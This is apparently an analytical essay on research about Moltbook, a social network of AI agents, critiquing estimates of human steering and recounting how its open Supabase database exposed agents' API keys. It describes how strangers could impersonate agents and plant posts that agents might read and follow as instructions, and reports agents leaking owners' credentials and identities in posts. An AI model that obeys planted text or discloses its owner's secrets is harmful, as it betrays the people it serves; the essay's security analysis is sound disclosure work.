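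10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts, which posted the same material on the same day. The one-minute burst is probably the main reason Jiang and colleagues found so many toxic posts in that hour.

On 5 February, four other accounts flooded the site with comments. EnronEnjoyer wrote 46,074, WinWard 40,219, MilkMan 30,970 and SlimeZone 14,136. Together they wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected up to that day. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% were from 5 February. EnronEnjoyer would have had to post about every two seconds for 24 hours to write its total in one day.

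The four accounts chose new posts with few upvotes. They commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared, while other commenters took 2.4 hours. Li suggests that the operator wanted the comments to be among the first readers saw.

At least two of the four accounts commented on the same post in 877 cases, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this as evidence of a single script that worked through a list of posts and commented from each account in turn. Separate scripts watching the same feed could also have reached a post at similar times, but it would be surprising for them to stay within seconds of each other so often, since the accounts typically waited several minutes before commenting.

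The text of the comments is harder to explain if the accounts had a single operator. Li used embeddings to measure how similar the comments were in meaning, with higher numbers for more similar comments. Pairs of comments from the same account in this group had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a sample of other commenters. One person using a few templates should have produced more repetition than usual. Li says the result counts against a single operator, and suggests that there were either several operators or a deliberate effort to vary the text.

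Li also compared comments across the four accounts and found an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as within each account. A single program generating all the comments and distributing them among the accounts would produce this result, but so could several programs writing varied replies to varied posts. A useful check would be to measure the similarity of other agents' comments on the same posts. Without it, the timing is better evidence of coordination than the text is against it, and neither shows how many people were involved.

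The four accounts' share of all comments also depends on the period. They wrote about 3.4% of the 3.86 million comments posted in the first two weeks, a total Li added up from Moltbook's own counts. Their share of the comments Li collected fell to 0.5% for 5 to 10 February, after they had almost stopped posting.

### Were there 88 agents for every owner?

The best-known figure about human control of Moltbook is Wiz's average of 88 registered agents per owner (1.5 million agents to 17,000 owners). Wiz also described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but most registered agents never wrote anything.

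The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?* reports that Gal Nagli, the head of threat exposure at Wiz, registered about 500,000 of the agents himself. Without these, the ratio of agents to people falls to about 59 to 1.

Most of the other accounts apparently had no owner on record. Jameson O'Reilly, who found the open database independently of Wiz, told Gizmodo that owners had verified only just over 16,000 of the accounts. If so, the 17,000 owners had about one verified agent each, and the ratio of 88 to 1 comes from dividing a huge number of unclaimed accounts by the number of people who had claimed other accounts.

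The ratio of agents to owners is also close to one among agents that wrote something. The first version of Li's paper, from 7 February, covers 22,020 agents that had posted or commented by 5 February and 18,651 X accounts that owned agents, or about 1.2 agents per owner. The version from 12 February covers 55,932 agents but still gives 18,651 owners. That owner count must come from the smaller dataset, so the 3 to 1 ratio between the later version's figures is misleading.

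Another dataset supports a low ratio of agents to owners. Zhang and colleagues found 27,269 agents over nine days, or 1.6 for each owner Wiz counted. The true ratio is probably lower, because more people claimed agents after Wiz looked at the database.

However, one person can have several X accounts. In Li's data, 30.9% of the owner accounts had no followers, and some people may have created such accounts just to claim more agents. If all of these accounts belonged to people already counted through another account, there would be 12,886 people with an average of about 1.7 agents each. The true average could be higher if people also used several accounts with followers, but there is no sign that it was near 88.

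A few people could have had many agents each despite the low average, and some agents' names suggest that they did. Li found 1,448 groups of three or more agents with the same base name, containing 6,823 agents in total, or 31% of all agents. One group had 167 agents called some version of "coalition_node". Another had 125 called some version of "Gpt", but many unrelated owners could have chosen that name.

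If each group had belonged to a single X account, the 22,020 agents could have had at most 16,645 owners, about 2,000 fewer than Li found. So at least some groups had several owner accounts, either because different people chose similar names or because one person claimed the agents with several X accounts.

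## Measuring how much posting was steered

*The Moltbook Illusion* is the best-known attempt to measure how often owners told their agents what to post, which can't be worked out from the number of owners. Li concludes that people drove the stories that made the site famous. The main evidence is the timing of posts. An agent left on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but an owner who prompts it whenever an idea comes up will make the intervals irregular.

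### The timing score

Li took the times of each agent's posts, calculated the gaps between them, and divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

An agent with four gaps of 4 hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, so it scores 1.3. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean puts different schedules on one scale. An agent that posts exactly every hour and one that posts exactly every day both score 0.

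Li left out comments because an agent can respond immediately when another agent mentions it, regardless of its timer. The method discards gaps under one second as duplicate submissions and needs at least five posts per agent. The later version of the paper, from 12 February, covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days.

| CoV | Li's category | Agents | Share of scored agents |
|---|---|---|---|
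| below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| above 2.0 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li counts the first two rows as autonomous (15.3%) and the last two as human-influenced (54.8%). These are shares of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to score, though the paper's summary calls them shares of "active agents". The other 46,094 agents, or 82.4%, had posted fewer than five times. Of all agents that wrote something, 2.7% were classed as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced.

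The estimate also changed a lot in five days. In Li's first version, from 7 February, 26.5% of scored agents were autonomous and 36.8% were human-influenced. That version covered 91,792 posts and required only three posts per agent. Li then both lengthened the period and raised the minimum, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

The minimum matters because short records can look regular by luck. An agent that posts at random times will have a CoV close to 1 over a long record. But three posts give only two gaps, which are often similar by chance, so the agent would score below 0.5 between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on which of the two standard formulas for the standard deviation one uses. With five posts the chance is still 13% to 20%, about the same as the 15.3% that Li found. Agents with dozens of posts would hardly ever score below 0.5 by luck, so luck can't explain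 every low score, but it probably explains some.

### How an unprompted agent can score as steered

Errors in the other direction are probably larger. A heartbeat makes an agent check the site regularly, but the agent may decide not to post. Suppose it visits every four hours and posts on each visit with probability p. The gap between posts, counted in visits, then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

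CoV = √(1 − p)

The score is below 0.5 only if 1 − p is below 0.25, which means the agent posts on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, which is "mixed", even if its owner never messages it. Over a long record, skipping visits at random can't raise the score above 1, so random skipping doesn't explain the human-influenced group.

Other ordinary habits can raise an agent's score without any prompting. An agent that posts every four hours, but only while its office computer is on from 8:00 to 20:00 on weekdays, would score about 1.46 because of the gaps over nights and weekends. An agent that visits every four hours and publishes three posts a minute apart each time would score about 1.40.

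Changes to Moltbook's instructions could also have this effect. The skill file that Willison quoted in January set a minimum of four hours between visits, while the version that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote sets 30 minutes. An agent that posted on every visit for five days under each rule would score 1.24. The change could affect Li's results only if it came before 10 February.

The most serious problem is the shutdown, when Moltbook went offline after someone discovered that its database was open. Li puts the outage at 44 hours. Suppose an agent posted every 4 hours whenever the site was running, leaving 60 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its mean gap would be 4.66 hours and the standard deviation 5.08, giving a CoV of 1.09, so the method would label the agent human-influenced despite its regular schedule.

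This isn't limited to an agent with 60 gaps. An agent posting every four hours would need more than 76 regular gaps to bring its score back below 1, but only 73 fit into fourteen days with a 44-hour break. So every agent that posts punctually every four hours would be classed as human-influenced, provided it has enough posts to be scored and posted on both sides of the break. The written method removes only gaps shorter than a second, so the scores include the outage unless the code does something the written method leaves out.

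Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. The autonomous share was 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February, 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February. The last two periods fall almost entirely after the stated outage, and their shares are about three times the figure for the full fourteen days. Li correctly says that irregularity shows up only in longer records, but a longer record can also include an outage. Short records also get more low scores by chance. The choice of period seems to affect the result at least as much as anything the owners did.

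### What irregular and regular timing can mean

Automated accounts can also post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same score for the 100 most active agents that were still writing at the end of their data in March, using posts and comments together. Of these, 99 scored well above the 0.7 cut-off for irregular timing. The accounts were plainly automated. Nearly all had a median gap of under four minutes, and the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They wrote in bursts and then went quiet, as a program does when it works through a list.

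A person presumably started each of these programs, so "human-influenced" may be loosely accurate. But starting a program is a different kind of influence from asking an assistant for a post about consciousness, and the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

Regular timing is just as ambiguous. A person can write one message and have a script post it every four hours, which would give a CoV of 0. In Li's data, 64% of a group of 156 posts about minting CLAW tokens were classified as autonomous, although most minting posts are commands. Li also found that the median autonomous agent posted 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for human-influenced agents. That is nearly twice the rate expected from one post per visit under the four-hour rule, so many of these agents probably ran on some other timer or weren't OpenClaw assistants.

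The score also describes an agent's whole record and is weak evidence about any one post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for ten days, and its owner dictates one extra post exactly halfway between two scheduled ones. The agent's CoV rises from 0 to 0.09, which is still "very regular". If the dictated post became famous, the method would attribute it to an autonomous agent.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for the heartbeat in the site's total activity instead, testing whether 220,461 comments from an unbroken 63.5 hours in early February bunched at any point in a four-hour cycle. On a scale from 0 (no bunching) to 1 (every comment at the same point in the cycle), the result was 0.03. This isn't strong evidence against Li's premise, because if thousands of agents each check the site every four hours but started at different times, their visits spread out evenly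 and the total shows no rhythm. But it means the data offer little independent support for the heartbeat, which the whole method depends on.

### Do other signs of steering agree with the timing?

If irregular timing indicates human involvement, agents that post irregularly should also show other signs of it. In the first version, they did to a small extent. The share of agents whose owner's X account had no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular agents to 28.5% among the least regular. The share whose posts showed clear signs of promotion or assigned tasks rose from 1.0% to 5.5%. Li argued that the agreement between separate signals validated the timing score.

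In the later version, the timing and content signals no longer agreed. The association between them was not statistically significant, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li then argued that the lack of association was informative too, because each signal must be capturing a different aspect of behaviour. That's possible, but if agreement between the signals supports the method, a lack of agreement should count against it, at least a little.

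The content measure may partly explain the lack of an association. The later version says in one place that a language model analysed all 226,938 posts, and in another that this analysis covered none of the extended dataset, which left only keyword matching. Such a crude measure could easily hide a real association.

Another result reversed between versions of the paper. In the first version, threads started by autonomous agents drew more comments on average than those started by human-influenced agents (24.8 against 21.8), and Li suggested that agents preferred one another's authentic posts. In the later version, which included five more days of data, threads started by human-influenced agents drew more (24.31 against 14.68), and Li suggested that people write to provoke replies. The reversal makes the result weak evidence for either explanation.

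Li also estimated how quickly human influence fades as agents reply to one another. In threads started by human-influenced agents, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in direct replies and 16 one level further down. In threads started by autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words. Li converts these into "half-lives" of 0.58 and 0.72 levels. But these figures mostly measure length. Comments are usually shorter than posts on any forum, and a 16-word reply could still follow the owner's idea exactly.

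### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li acknowledges that the data contain no posts of known origin, and uses the shutdown as the main check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's API key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that the score separates agents that people were steering from those that ran on their own.

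The comparison is partly circular. An agent that posted shortly before the shutdown and again right after it has the whole outage in its record, which raises its irregularity score even if it otherwise posted regularly. Agents that came back quickly would therefore tend to look irregular even if nobody had steered them. The 36.9% baseline is also out of date. It matches the human-influenced share in the first version, but the overall share in the later version is 54.8%.

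Li also gives two incompatible accounts of who resumed posting first. In one passage, Li says human operators drove the first wave of posts. In another, Li explains the high autonomous share between 3 and 6 February by saying that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners got involved. The two figures can both be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the two explanations can't, because a reset of every key would have stopped the heartbeat agents as well.

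Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the speed of an agent's return measures its owner's attention more directly than it measures who chose the words of its posts. An owner who checks on an agent every morning but never suggests a post would reconnect it quickly, while one who dictated a single joke and lost interest might never reconnect it.

It is unclear how long the site was down. Li says the outage lasted from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. A restart at the same time on 2 February would make it 44 hours, so one of the dates may be a day off. With a 68-hour gap, the regular agent in the earlier example would score 1.61 instead of 1.09.

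Neither outage length fits the other data. The unbroken run of comments that Eziz analysed began at 04:20 UTC on 2 February, so if the site went down when Li says it did, it was down for at most about 35 hours. Li's first version also reports 101 comments on 2 February from the four accounts that later flooded the site, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a burst of activity around 1 and 2 February.

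Part of the silence may be due to posts missing from Li's data. Tunguz collected 98,353 posts dated up to 2 February, more than the 91,792 that Li had up to 5 February. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 122,438 about five days after the launch. Li's first dataset must therefore have missed tens of thousands of posts. Eziz's archive also has no comments between 10:37 on 31 January and 04:20 on 2 February, although it has 38,166 posts from that period. Eziz thinks comment collection probably failed, but can't rule out a real pause in commenting.

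Missing data distorts the timing score as much as a real outage does. An agent that posted every four hours would still have a long gap in its record if the collection missed two days of its posts.

A better version of the experiment would score each agent only on its posts before the shutdown and then compare how soon regular and irregular agents returned. This would remove the circularity, but few agents had posted five times by then.

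### Tracing six themes to their first posters

Li's most quoted conclusion is about the themes that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest match, looked up the timing score of the agent that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | First match (UTC) | First poster's timing | Fall after the restart |
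|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | irregular | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | very irregular | 2.48-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | very irregular | 2.88-fold |
| Manifestos against humans | 30 January, 01:01 | mixed (0.88) | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | not given | not classified | 3.93-fold |
| Private languages | not given | not classified | 1.55-fold |

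Li concludes that people probably started the first four themes. Li attributes "my human" to Moltbook's skill file and describes the evidence on private languages as mixed. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent.

That last finding is about what one would expect if a theme's first poster were no different from any other agent. Only four of the first posters have a score, and only 15.3% of scored agents counted as autonomous. Four scored agents picked at random would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones and a 39% chance of including at least three human-influenced ones.

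The first posters were also, by definition, active before the shutdown. If they kept posting afterwards, their posting records include the outage, which makes a high score even more likely.

A theme may not have started with its earliest keyword match. The consciousness keywords include "awareness" and "existence", and the first match is the early post about error correction. The manifesto keywords include "humans are", which would also match "humans are asleep". Another agent could have posted the idea earlier in different words, or come up with it independently an hour later.

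Li's argument relies heavily on the declines. Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if its first poster scored above 1 or if its share more than halved after the restart. The manifestos met only the second condition. Li reasons that when owners had to reconnect their agents, content that needed people's effort would disappear, while content the agents produced by themselves would persist.

Fading novelty explains the declines at least as well. Casual posts, such as greetings and personal updates, fell by 59.8% after the restart, or about 2.5-fold. That is almost exactly the decline in posts about consciousness and cryptocurrency, and nobody supposes that greetings were a hoax. "My human" fell more than either of them, and Li doesn't attribute that phrase to prompting by owners. (Li suggests that the shutdown had disrupted Moltbook's suggestions, but gives no direct evidence that it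 did.)

The timing of the declines supports the same conclusion. The themes kept falling, but if reconnecting was the obstacle, they should have dropped at once and then recovered somewhat as more owners came back. In the data up to 5 February, the manifestos' share was down about threefold and that of "my human" about 2.5-fold. In the data up to 10 February, both showed the larger falls given in the table.

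Many owners also gave up early. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by the last two days of their data, and that the largest group had last appeared around 1 or 2 February. Regular agents stopped posting too. Li reports that 474 of the 629 agents classed as autonomous in the first ten days posted nothing in the days that followed. A daily count of each theme from 28 January would help separate the explanations, because fading novelty should appear before the shutdown as well as after it.

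Li's last piece of evidence is that, on average, 91% of the material on these themes was at the top level of threads and only 9% was in replies. This would mean that people introduced the themes in posts and agents didn't discuss them in replies. But Li had all the posts in the collection and only 11.6% of the comments. For consciousness, 88.3% of 14,783 matches were at the top level. If the missing comments mentioned consciousness as often as the collected ones, the top-level share would be a little under half. This is a rough estimate, since Li collected comments from busy threads first, but it suggests that agents talked about consciousness in replies far more than the 88.3% figure implies.

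None of this shows that agents came up with the themes by themselves. Li may well be right that a person wrote the Church of Molt's announcement, but the timing data provide very little evidence for it.

### Can anyone tell who was behind a single post?

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that no method could settle this for a single post. Their argument has three premises:

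- An owner can give an agent any instructions in private, before anyone starts observing it.
- An observer sees only the text, its timing, the community it appears in, and the votes and replies it gets.
- For any post that an agent might write by itself, some private instruction would lead it to write the same post. An owner could tell it to write about a given topic, in the style of a given submolt, at around a given time.

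An observer therefore can't tell which origin is the true one, because everything they can see is compatible with both. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to an exact text and a time to post it. The paper considers only the two extremes, on the grounds that if even these look alike, finer distinctions are hopeless. It calls the claim a conjecture.

The third premise is easy to accept, since an owner can always dictate the exact words. The step to the conclusion is weaker, because two explanations can both be possible without being equally likely. An owner could have written a dull technical reply posted at four in the morning, but seems to have little reason to. The argument rules out certainty about a single post but still allows a reasonable guess. Nobody can put a probability on that guess, because nobody has a large set of Moltbook posts whose origin is known.

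The argument shows that an observer can't prove a post was the agent's own idea, because an owner could always have asked for it. But an observer might still be able to tell that a post was instructed, if it contains something only the owner knew or quotes the instruction by mistake. *Behind the Prompt* allows for this and reports that 26.8% of posts disclosed private information such as credentials, locations or the owner's identity. That figure is weak evidence of steering, because it comes from simple text patterns and an agent could disclose such things without being told to post.

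The first premise would fail if Moltbook published agents' instructions, as the paper acknowledges. Publishing only the personality file would reveal less of an owner's influence, since the owner could still make requests in a private chat. The paper also assumes that an agent wrote every post, but people could post through the API without using a model.

### Fast reactions and large groups

*Behind the Prompt* accepts two kinds of partial evidence. The first is speed. If an agent posts about an unexpected event before anyone could have written and sent an instruction, the post is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow reaction isn't evidence either way, because an agent can post late with or without an instruction.

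Eziz found that only 9.6% of comments in the first week got a direct reply, but half of those replies came within 4.55 seconds. About 10,700 replies, equal to roughly 5% of all the comments in the data, therefore came too fast for a person to have read the comment and told an agent how to answer. But a model didn't necessarily use judgement in writing them. A script with ready-made text can reply in four seconds, and an owner can tell an agent in advance to answer everything with an advertisement.

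The second kind of evidence comes from comparing large groups of agents. The paper scored 46,872 agents on five signals, including karma, a verified email address and a link to an owner's account, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. One-off posters made up 17.8% of the top group and 52.4% of the bottom group. The top group also posted in more submolts and varied its style more.

The top group's timing was also less regular. On a scale that normally runs from −1 for perfect regularity to 0 for random timing and 1 for extreme bursts, the top group averaged −0.02 and the bottom group −0.33. If Li's reading is right, the agents with the best-established accounts and owners were steered more. That may be true, since an owner who verifies an account may also prompt the agent more often. But many agents in the bottom group had posted very little, and short records tend to look regular.

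With groups this large, the averages are precise, but researchers can't use them to estimate how many posts people steered, because nobody knows how steering differs between the groups. To find out, they would need some agents whose instructions they know.

A sudden change in behaviour after Moltbook changed its own instructions is better evidence of steering than an irregular posting schedule, because the new instructions reached many agents at a known time. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six such changes in archived copies of the files. Fixed limits on posting altered behaviour immediately, while general advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the heartbeat checklist. They also link a redesign of the checklist to a halving of daily posts after 1 March, though some of that fall could be due to agents leaving. This evidence shows steering by the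 site rather than by individual owners.

### The range that the evidence supports

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, looked at about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called the question of who wrote what "fundamentally ambiguous". It also thought that people could influence the agents through several channels that Moltbook's design couldn't close. Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and presents the timing method as the way to overcome it. Because that method has problems, the institute's judgement has held up better. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* notes that the exposed database also makes it impossible to know how many posts from the first days came from the agents themselves.

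By Li's labels, at least 9.6% of the agents that wrote something were human-influenced and at least 2.7% were autonomous. The rest were mixed or had too few posts to classify. The steered share of agents could therefore be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.3%, even before allowing for mistakes in the labels. The 54.8% figure is not an estimate of the share of Moltbook's posts that people wrote or requested.

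The amount of steered posting also depends on what counts as steering. If steering includes personality files and Moltbook's own instructions, nearly every OpenClaw agent was steered. *When Agents Talk* takes roughly this view, describing the agents as having "delegated agency", in which automated systems carry out what people set up. Its findings on harmful posts don't depend on Li's estimate, because a malicious instruction is dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote it.

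If steering means only that a person requested or dictated a particular post, the data don't support any percentage. The volume of posts is compatible with even a very high percentage. Li's first version has 91,792 posts and 18,651 owner accounts, or about five posts per owner in nine days, and a keen owner could easily have requested that many. Some replies came too fast for a person to have dictated them, but the traced screenshots and spam campaigns show that people did direct some of the activity. Harlan Stewart's description of a mixture, with requested posts as a middle category, is still about as precise as the evidence allows.

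Researchers could test the timing method directly on agents whose instructions are known. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran in spring 2026 could serve as a small first sample, because Wilson's team controlled their files and schedule. If agents that visited every 20 minutes without individual prompting still scored above 1, irregular timing would be a poor sign of human involvement. For a larger test, researchers could ask volunteer owners to share their private chats with their agents, which would show which posts the owners had requested. Volunteers may steer their agents less than marketers do, so the result would need some correction before anyone applied it to the whole site.

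## The exposed database

Until the night of 31 January 2026, anyone with some technical knowledge could read and change Moltbook's database without an account or password. So even if a post's timing, style and owner all point to a particular agent, somebody else may have written it.

### How the fault worked

A site like Moltbook keeps its data in database tables, with one row for each agent, post or message. On many sites, the browser sends requests to a program on the site's server, which checks what the visitor may see before fetching anything from the database. Building such a program takes work, so some developers instead rent a hosted database that browsers can contact directly. Moltbook used one called Supabase.

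A browser needs the database's address and a key to contact it. Both are in the code that the site sends to every visitor, where anyone can find them with the browser's built-in tools. Supabase is designed to work this way. The public key only identifies which customer's database a request is for, and does not act as a password. Row-level security protects the data, using rules in the database that determine which rows each visitor may read, add or change.

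Suppose a table has three rows, for agents A, B and C, each with the agent's name and secret API key. If a rule lets owners read only their own rows, A's owner will get one row when requesting the whole table, and a stranger will get none. Without any rules, the stranger will get all three rows, including the keys.

Moltbook had no such rules. When Wiz used the public key to request the names and API keys of a few agents, it got the keys of some of the site's top agents instead of an empty list or an error. Jameson O'Reilly, who found the fault separately, thought Moltbook had either never turned on row-level security for the table of agents or turned it on without writing any rules. The first is more likely, because the database software Supabase runs on blocks ordinary visitors from every row when row-level security is on but has no rules.

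Wiz didn't have a list of the tables, but when it guessed a table name wrong, the error message suggested a real one. Wiz eventually found about 4.75 million exposed records.

### What was open

| Exposed item | Amount | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' API keys | about 1.5 million | post, comment and send messages as any agent |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | stored with each agent | claim an agent before its owner did |
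| Email addresses | about 35,000 | learn addresses that people had expected to stay private |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | read them and use any credentials they contained |
| Published posts | all | rewrite the title and text |

An API key gave control of an agent's Moltbook account, but not of the assistant itself, and it didn't give access to the owner's computer or inbox. The risk to those was indirect, since an intruder could plant text on Moltbook that the agent might later read and follow as instructions.

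Some of the private conversations contained plain-text API keys for OpenAI's models. Anyone who copied a key could run those models at the owner's expense. Closing Moltbook's database would not disable copied keys, which only their owners could cancel.

Most of the email addresses probably belonged to people who had signed up for a planned product for developers, not to owners of agents. Wiz found 29,631 of these sign-up addresses, and a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) mentions the addresses of more than 6,000 owners. The total is roughly 35,600, which probably explains the figure of 35,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, perhaps because it counts only the sign-ups.

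O'Reilly told Gizmodo that an attacker could have claimed any of 1.47 million unverified accounts before their legitimate owners did. That was technically possible, but probably few of the accounts had an owner waiting to claim them.

Besides the missing rules, Moltbook also stored API keys in a usable form. NHIMG, an industry group that deals with the credentials programs use, recommends storing them only as hashes. A hash is a scrambled version of a key that lets a server check the key but can't practically be turned back into it. If Moltbook had stored only hashes, a stranger could still have read the table of agents but couldn't have used it to post as them.

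### Two discoveries and four fixes

O'Reilly had already published several flaws in the assistant software and had tricked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, into registering on Moltbook. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, O'Reilly contacted Schlicht and offered to help with security. Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had. The exchange seems to have been about the Grok flaw. A day passed without another reply, and O'Reilly then found the open database.

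404 Media confirmed the discovery by viewing the list of keys and using the fault to change O'Reilly's Moltbook account, with his permission. O'Reilly pointed out that the exposed keys included the one for Andrej Karpathy's agent. Karpathy is a co-founder of OpenAI and has 1.9 million followers on X. A stranger could have used the key to post a cryptocurrency scam or a made-up opinion about AI safety as Karpathy's agent.

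Wiz found the same fault independently, within minutes of starting to look around the site as an ordinary visitor. Its report includes a timeline of the repair (all times UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook through X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the fault |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes the tables of private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
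| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the developer sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

The repair took a little over three hours from first contact. Moltbook restricted access to the tables a few at a time, beginning with the ones that held secrets. After the first two fixes, anyone could still change the posts. Posts are public, so there was no reason to stop people from reading them, but permission to change a table is separate from permission to read it.

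Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a post with a note about its security test. The fix at 00:44 then prevented Wiz from restoring the original, and the Moltbook team deleted the note a few hours later.

BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* says O'Reilly also reached Schlicht through X and sent specific repair instructions. It's unclear whether his report or Wiz's led to the first fix.

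### How long the site was down, and when the keys changed

Wiz and 404 Media describe the repair without mentioning a shutdown. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* says Moltbook went offline temporarily and forced a reset of every agent's key. Only Li gives exact times. Li states a duration of 44 hours, but the listed start (17:35 UTC on 31 January) and end are about 68 hours apart. Li's introduction puts the start on 1 February, which would make the duration 44 hours.

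A complete 44-hour outage is hard to reconcile with the data, whichever date is wrong. If it began at 17:35 on 1 February, there should be no posts or comments from 2 February, and if it began a day earlier, there should be none from 1 February. But *MoltNet* (2026) lists the dates covered by nine collections of Moltbook data, and four of them have data for both days. The unbroken run of comments in Eziz's archive, which starts at 04:20 UTC on 2 February, also continues through the time when Li says the site restarted.

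The start time on 31 January is doubtful too. Wiz changed a post seven hours later, and its report includes a picture of the changed post on Moltbook, which suggests that the site was running. The change alone would not show this, because a database can stay reachable while the website is down. If the site was running, and comments were arriving again by 04:20 on 2 February, any continuous outage after Wiz's test lasted less than 28 hours, and possibly much less.

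The evidence for the key reset is also weak. Li and VKTR both report one, but NHIMG later reviewed the published accounts and found none that confirmed it. O'Reilly told Gizmodo at the start of February that he assumed Moltbook had not replaced the keys, though he doesn't seem to have tested this.

O'Reilly thought so because replacing every key would lock out every agent. As BeyondMachines explains, Moltbook had no login page or password recovery for owners, so an agent's key was its only means of access. O'Reilly suggested letting agents exchange an old key for a new one during a grace period, or emailing new keys to the owners. But a thief with a copied key could make the exchange first, and Moltbook apparently had email addresses for only about 6,000 of its 17,000 owners.

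I think the reset probably did happen, most likely on 1 February or early on 2 February. A reset that forced thousands of owners to reconnect their agents by hand should have interrupted commenting, but Eziz's data shows no interruption over the next two and a half days. Moltbook could have replaced the keys gradually, though, which might not have left a visible gap. Any keys copied before 23:29 on 31 January would have kept working until the reset.

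### Did anyone misuse it?

Few uses of the fault have been confirmed. 404 Media changed O'Reilly's account, Wiz changed one post, and both looked at data they should not have been able to see. Wiz says it deleted everything it had collected. According to NHIMG, nobody has publicly identified a malicious attacker, and none of the reports it reviewed confirms that anyone else downloaded the database in bulk.

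NHIMG also cites a March TechCrunch article, which reported that people had used the exposed credentials to impersonate agents and write some of the alarming viral posts. In it, Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso says that "you could grab any token you wanted" and pretend to be another agent. Ahl describes what was possible in this quote, but doesn't identify a post that someone wrote with stolen credentials.

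However, the lack of a known attacker is only slightly reassuring. Reading a table leaves no trace on the public site, and a post sent with a copied key looks like any other. Any evidence of misuse is probably in server logs that outsiders can't see. Two unconnected parties also found the fault at about the same time, one of them within minutes, so a third could plausibly have found it and kept quiet.

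Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly says when the fault began. If nobody had ever turned the setting on, the tables would have been open for about three and a half days, starting with the launch on 28 January.

### Using posts and votes from those days as data

A stranger could edit a post's text in the database while leaving the author's name and original timestamp unchanged. Researchers who downloaded the post later would see no sign of the change and would attribute the new text to the original agent. The edit would not affect that agent's timing score.

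Vote counts and karma are even less reliable. Wiz's report includes the database record of KingMolt, the agent that claimed to rule the site, which had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Scripts that voted repeatedly could have produced that karma total, or a person could have typed it into the database. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook introduced a limit of 100 comments a day per agent on 31 January, but someone writing directly to the database could probably have bypassed it.

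How much this matters depends on the period a dataset covers. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) compares six collections. One, the 44,000 posts that Jiang and colleagues sorted by topic and toxicity, comes entirely from the days when the database was exposed, as do the data in Holtz's study. Brach and colleagues' own collection has 232,000 posts and runs to 7 February, so roughly a fifth of it could be from before the repair.

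By contrast, those 44,000 posts would be only about 1% of the 4.2 million that De Marzo and colleagues collected up to October. They found that upvotes grow more slowly than comments in every part of the data they checked, so tampering in January can't explain the result.

How much tampering matters also depends on the question. If someone rewrote 50 posts out of 44,000, the share of greetings would barely change. But a single edit could change which post had the most upvotes, or which agent seemed to be the first to mention a church. The four themes for which Li gives a first post all began between 28 and 30 January, when a stranger could have written the post with a copied key or altered it afterwards. This is another reason not to infer a theme's origin from the timing of its first post.

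Researchers could look for some kinds of tampering by comparing archives. Holtz downloaded the site on the morning of 31 January, and others downloaded many of the same posts in February. If a post's text differs between the two, somebody changed it in the meantime, possibly the agent itself if Moltbook allowed edits. Brach and colleagues kept the original post identifiers in their published data, which would make matching easier. This method would miss any change made before the first download.

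### Was the AI-written code to blame?

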